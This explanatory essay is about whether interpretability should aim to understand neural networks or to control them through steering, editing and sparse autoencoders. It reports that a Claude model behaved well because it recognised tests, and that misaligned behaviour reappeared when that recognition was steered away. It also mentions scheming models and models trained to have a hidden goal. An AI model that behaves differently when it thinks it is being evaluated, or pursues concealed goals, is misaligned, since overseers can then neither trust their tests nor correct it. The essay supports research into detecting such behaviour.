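People who study a protein model or a chess network usually want to learn something from it. Many other researchers look for a network's concepts to change what it does. Anthropic, for example, found an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models. When its researchers strengthened the feature, Claude kept mentioning the bridge. Researchers call this *steering*, changing a network's activations to push its output in a chosen direction.

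Understanding and control have different standards of success. An attempt to understand a network succeeds if it gives a true account of how the network works, usually tested by whether the account predicts new observations. An attempt to control a network succeeds if it reliably changes the behaviour it was meant to change without affecting other behaviour. People can achieve either aim without the other. Sailors prevented scurvy with lemon juice long before anyone knew about vitamin C, and astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but can't prevent one.

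### Control without understanding, and the reverse

Neel Nanda and his colleagues describe a case of control with little understanding in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against developers' intentions). The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a steering vector for test recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had calculated the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and knew little about how the model recognised tests. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which had taken far more research, did no better.

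However, the 8% is informative only if the vector did what its name suggests. Subtracting it might have made the model behave badly for another reason, such as general damage to its judgement. Google DeepMind's researchers call this a core difficulty of such work. Anthropic could change the behaviour without understanding it, but needed some understanding to interpret the change.

Researchers can understand part of a network without being able to control the network's output through it. They may know exactly what one attention head contributes to an answer and still be unable to change the answer much by disabling the head, because later components compensate for most of the missing contribution.

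Language models can also counteract steering as they write. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards the topic of body positions while it answered a mathematics question. They found signs that the model detects when its answer has gone off topic and corrects itself. They have not traced the whole circuit because they had an SAE for only one layer. They also did not test whether the model resists steering towards harmful content.

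### Editing a fact without finding it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the layer where a language model stores a fact is the best place to change that fact. The tests used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

To find where the model held each fact, they used *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the next word after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" cut this to 0.001. The researchers then copied activations from the normal run into the noisy one, a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

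tracing effect = (*p*(restored) − *p*(noisy)) / (*p*(normal) − *p*(noisy))

If copying some layers raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461/0.922 = 0.5. A high value means those layers carry information that helps the model recall the fact.

The researchers next tried to replace each fact with a false one, for example by making the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They used ROME, which changes the weights of a single layer and was then one of the best editing methods. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the maximum possible increase.

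Edits did not generally work better in layers with a large tracing effect, as they should have if tracing found the right place to edit. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

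ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little failure to predict. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored edits by whether the new answer also appeared for reworded prompts, and by whether similar facts stayed unchanged. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer despite the noise. Only on this last task, which closely resembles tracing, did tracing clearly help with prediction, and it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

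Hase and colleagues explain this by suggesting that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Each layer of a transformer adds to the same running list of numbers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute, and a successful edit doesn't reveal where the fact was originally stored. They still think causal tracing can show where a model carries information, but in their view that is a different question from where best to intervene. Their evidence comes from short English statements of fact and from two models that are small by current standards.

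### What a successful intervention establishes

Many interpretability researchers use control as evidence of understanding. They find a part of the network that seems to represent a concept and change it. If the output changes as expected, they take this as evidence that they were right. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined how much a successful edit shows about where a network represents a concept.

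Researchers repeated an earlier experiment on truthfulness with Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, using questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They trained a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, and chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these heads, they subtracted the average activation for false answers from the average for true ones, and added the resulting direction to the head's activations while the model wrote. The model's answers became more truthful and stayed informative. The same procedure on 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. These results look like good evidence that the chosen heads represent truthfulness.

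Wang and Veitch then looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads, by training the edit to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely. The edit changes the running list of numbers *r* to

*r*′ = *r* + (*a* · *o*) *W b*

Here *o* contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer, and *W* is the table that converts those outputs into additions to *r*. Training finds *b*, the direction to add, and *a*, which sets how strongly to add it for each input. The researchers confined the edit to certain heads by keeping the entries of *b* at zero for all the others.

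Editing the 16 chosen heads this way made the model about as truthful as training across all its layers did, but so did editing many of the random sets. The researchers then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them each worked as well as the full training. None of the five had an accurate probe. If several unrelated heads work equally well, truthfulness can't be located in one special head.

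For example, suppose later layers produce a true answer whenever the first number in *r* is above 1. Head A normally supplies that number, while head B supplies another number that later layers use for punctuation. An edit that makes head B add 2 to the first number will also produce true answers, even though head B did not affect whether answers were true before the edit.

Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit is "little to no evidence" that the edited location encodes the behaviour. Their experiment covers one behaviour in one model, and the chosen heads kept a slight advantage when they measured the probabilities of fixed answers instead of the text the model wrote. The conclusion is most convincing for edits trained to produce a desired result, because training can put the necessary information into the edit itself.

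Other interventions leave less room for this. McCoy and colleagues moved "clever" from one person to another in a model's representation of a sentence, calculating the change from an equation they had fitted to the activations, not to the desired answers. Success of this kind is better evidence that the model represents which word has which role, though the model might also hold the same information elsewhere.

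A successful intervention therefore shows that the later layers respond to a particular change in a particular way. It doesn't show whether the network makes that change itself in normal use, whether a change elsewhere would have the same effect, or whether the researchers' name for the direction is accurate. It also shows nothing about the outside world. If strengthening a feature reliably makes a language model write that red enrages bulls, the researchers can control what the model writes, but the statement is still false.

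### Steering towards concepts chosen in advance

If the aim is control, a method should be judged against other ways to get the same behaviour, the simplest of which is to prompt the model for it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) introduced *AxBench* to make such comparisons on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's language model Gemma 2. They tested two layers of each model, with 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts from the labels of existing SAE features for those layers, so each concept should have had a matching feature.

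For the steering test, the researchers gave a model ordinary instructions and tried to make it bring in a concept as it answered. Another language model then rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the overall score 0. A fluent answer only about the Golden Gate Bridge would therefore score 0 if the user wanted a recipe. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the strength of each intervention and the other half to score it.

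Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than a steering vector made by subtracting one average activation from another. Of the methods that change activations, only ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues designed themselves, came close to prompting and fine-tuning. It learns a direction for each concept from labelled examples.

The second test was to detect whether a text involved a concept. Some texts used a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that respond only to the word. The simple difference between averages was among the best methods, and SAEs again did worse.

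*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a further comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task they trained one classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 and another on SAE features of the same activations. The SAE classifier did no better, even when training examples were few, one answer was much rarer than the other, or some labels were wrong.

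One reason is that an SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, so its features lose some information. Researchers had hoped that cleaner features would make up for this when data were scarce or unusual. Google DeepMind's team had also predicted that SAE classifiers would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of text, but it reports that this prediction was mostly wrong.

Part of the problem may be the choice of features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that SAEs came close to the fine-tuning method LoRA on AxBench when they used supervision to choose and label the features. They call this a partial rebuttal. It suggests that SAEs contain useful steering directions that automatic labels had described badly. But the best results here depend on supervision, and an SAE's main advantage is that it needs no labelled examples.

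Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) use labelled examples from the start. *Aggregate and conquer* describes their method, and the version published in *Science* in 2026 applies it to 512 concepts, all listed in advance. For each concept, they write or collect prompts that do and don't involve it, sometimes as few as 64. They then train a classifier on each layer's activations and use it to find the direction that matters most for recognising the concept.

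The classifier can learn curved boundaries, so the direction that matters may differ between prompts. The researchers therefore calculate the gradient *g* for each prompt, which lists how fast the classifier's output changes with each neuron, and average the table of products *g g*ᵀ. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the gradients for two prompts are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The average gradient is (0, 0), which would suggest that neither neuron matters. But both tables have a 4 for the first neuron and zeros elsewhere, so their average correctly picks out the first neuron. To steer, the researchers add the resulting direction *c* to the activation *h* for every word in each layer:

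*h*′ = *h* + ε*c*

They chose the strength ε separately for each concept and model. In this way they made models write in other human languages, different programming languages or Shakespearean English, and combined several concepts by adding their directions.

The same directions can detect concepts. In one test, their method used the activations of a small version of Llama to recognise false statements invented by a language model, with 93.8% accuracy. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, reached 65.2% on the same material, but the researchers only prompted it, whereas they trained their own classifiers on labelled examples from the test. Ordinary logistic regression, combined across layers in the same way, reached 93.5%, so most of the advantage in this test came from training on activations and little from the new way of finding directions.

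The researchers found the directions by training classifiers to recognise concepts, which didn't guarantee that adding a direction would make a model express the concept. It did, which shows that the direction is connected to both recognition and output. But the method returns a direction for any concept on the list, whether or not the model treats it as a unit, and it can't find concepts that nobody listed. The evidence therefore supports a more limited claim than the one made by Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, one of the researchers, who told MIT News that the results show that language models "have these concepts in them".

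### Searching for concepts nobody has specified

Peng and colleagues, three of whom also developed the theory of atomic features, use this limit to defend SAEs. They divide tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. In AxBench and the 113 classification tasks, the concept is an input, since researchers name it and then detect it or steer towards it. They accept that SAEs may be worse than simpler methods at these tasks, but argue that SAEs are much better suited to tasks where the concept is an output and the researcher wants to find out which concept answers a question.

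For example, a researcher may want to know which concepts make people click on news headlines. Probes and steering vectors can't help her start, because she has to choose a concept before using them. An SAE trained on headlines produces a long list of candidates, such as protests, economic inequality and direct commands. She can then check which features are more active in headlines that get more clicks. Movva and colleagues have used SAEs this way on headlines and on speeches in the US Congress, where they looked for concepts that predict a speaker's party.

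Surprise can count as "unknown" here even if the researcher is familiar with the idea, as long as she doesn't know that surprising headlines get more clicks. In the AlphaZero study's terms, surprise belongs to the overlap between human and machine knowledge. The discovery would be a new correlation about readers, which she could confirm with headlines that weren't used in the search.

Some criticisms of SAEs matter less when researchers use them to suggest hypotheses about which headlines get clicks. A second SAE might divide the headlines differently and suggest other hypotheses, but researchers would still test each one against readers' clicks. It also doesn't matter whether the language model uses the feature. Both problems do matter when the question is about the model itself, such as which concepts it uses when it adds numbers or plans a line of verse. Peng and colleagues also count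 work on such questions among the successes of SAEs.

Peng and colleagues' argument explains the pattern of results well, but it supports any method that lists candidates, not SAEs in particular. A network's own neurons also provide such a list, and Arora and colleagues found them to be about as sparse as SAE features. The division also isn't absolute, because Peng and colleagues themselves cite newer work in which SAEs do better at acting on known concepts.

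Google DeepMind's team had reached a similar view after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. The team still regards SAEs as a powerful way to find unexpected things in a model, but recommends building a set of labelled examples instead when researchers already know what they want to study. It has made SAE research a lower priority.

### Which aim should guide research

That experience was one reason Nanda's team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. In its SAE research, the team had measured progress mainly by how accurately an SAE with a given sparsity rebuilt activations. Nobody could say how much a smaller error mattered, since the error never came close to zero. The team now recommends *proxy tasks*, practical tests that stand in for a larger goal, and advises researchers to try simple methods such as prompting and probes before developing complicated ones. It argues that the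 field's useful results so far have come from partial understanding.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal of full understanding a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He gives two main reasons. First, different internal causes can produce the same behaviour, so behavioural tests may not distinguish a well-intentioned model from a scheming one. Second, a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working in the next model without warning. He compares using such a fix to changing a program's settings at random until an error goes away.

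Gao also argues that full understanding is a specific enough goal to measure. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its description, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and see how much worse the model performs. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this type, so there is plenty of room to measure improvement.

Gao's main evidence of progress is a comparison between two circuits. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of a language model with more than two dozen attention heads, which together have over 1,500 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, his team did this by training new models with few connections, while the earlier researchers studied an existing model. Gao acknowledges this difference and hopes that researchers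 can adapt the method to existing models.

A reply to his essay questions whether full understanding is possible, because a large language model contains so much detail about the world that no person could hold an account of it in mind. The commenter sees little difference between the pragmatic approach and one that aims only to answer particular questions more reliably. Even with this more modest goal, the results of interventions are hard to interpret because parts of a network can compensate for changes to other parts.

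In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah, who led the work behind "Zoom In", gives a reason for wanting more than partial understanding. He would like to be able to say that a model will never deliberately do a certain harmful thing. Testing can't establish this, because testers can try only some situations. In principle, researchers could establish it by finding all the model's features and showing that none of them takes part in such behaviour. But a single missed feature, perhaps one that is active once in millions of words, could make the conclusion false, which is why Olah considers superposition the central problem. He says researchers are nowhere near making such a statement.

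Olah's argument sets a much higher standard than control usually requires. It doesn't establish that researchers must understand a network before they can steer it, nor does he claim that it does. He also says he has a motive unrelated to safety, a belief he calls "semi-rational" that networks are full of beautiful structure that people will find if they look.

A proxy task can test understanding, so the dispute is not simply between understanding and control. In one example from Google DeepMind, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Correctly predicting a model's behaviour is also evidence of understanding. The two sides differ more over how much understanding researchers need, and over whether each project should have to show a practical benefit within a few years.

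A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. A commenter on *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) worries that judging research by practical scores will drive out work on understanding, because interpretability researchers must then compete with methods that don't use the model's internals. For example, a researcher who judged SAEs only by their steering scores on AxBench might drop them before learning whether they are good at finding unexpected concepts.

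In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research orientations. They also ask whether understanding models makes them safer, and list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks.

Researchers could test Gao's claim that fixes last longer when people understand how they work. They could correct the same unwanted behaviour in one model twice, once with a steering vector whose workings nobody has studied and once with a change based on a well-tested circuit. They would then apply both methods to the next few generations of the model. If the circuit-based method kept working for longer, or showed warning signs before it failed, the extra understanding would have improved control.
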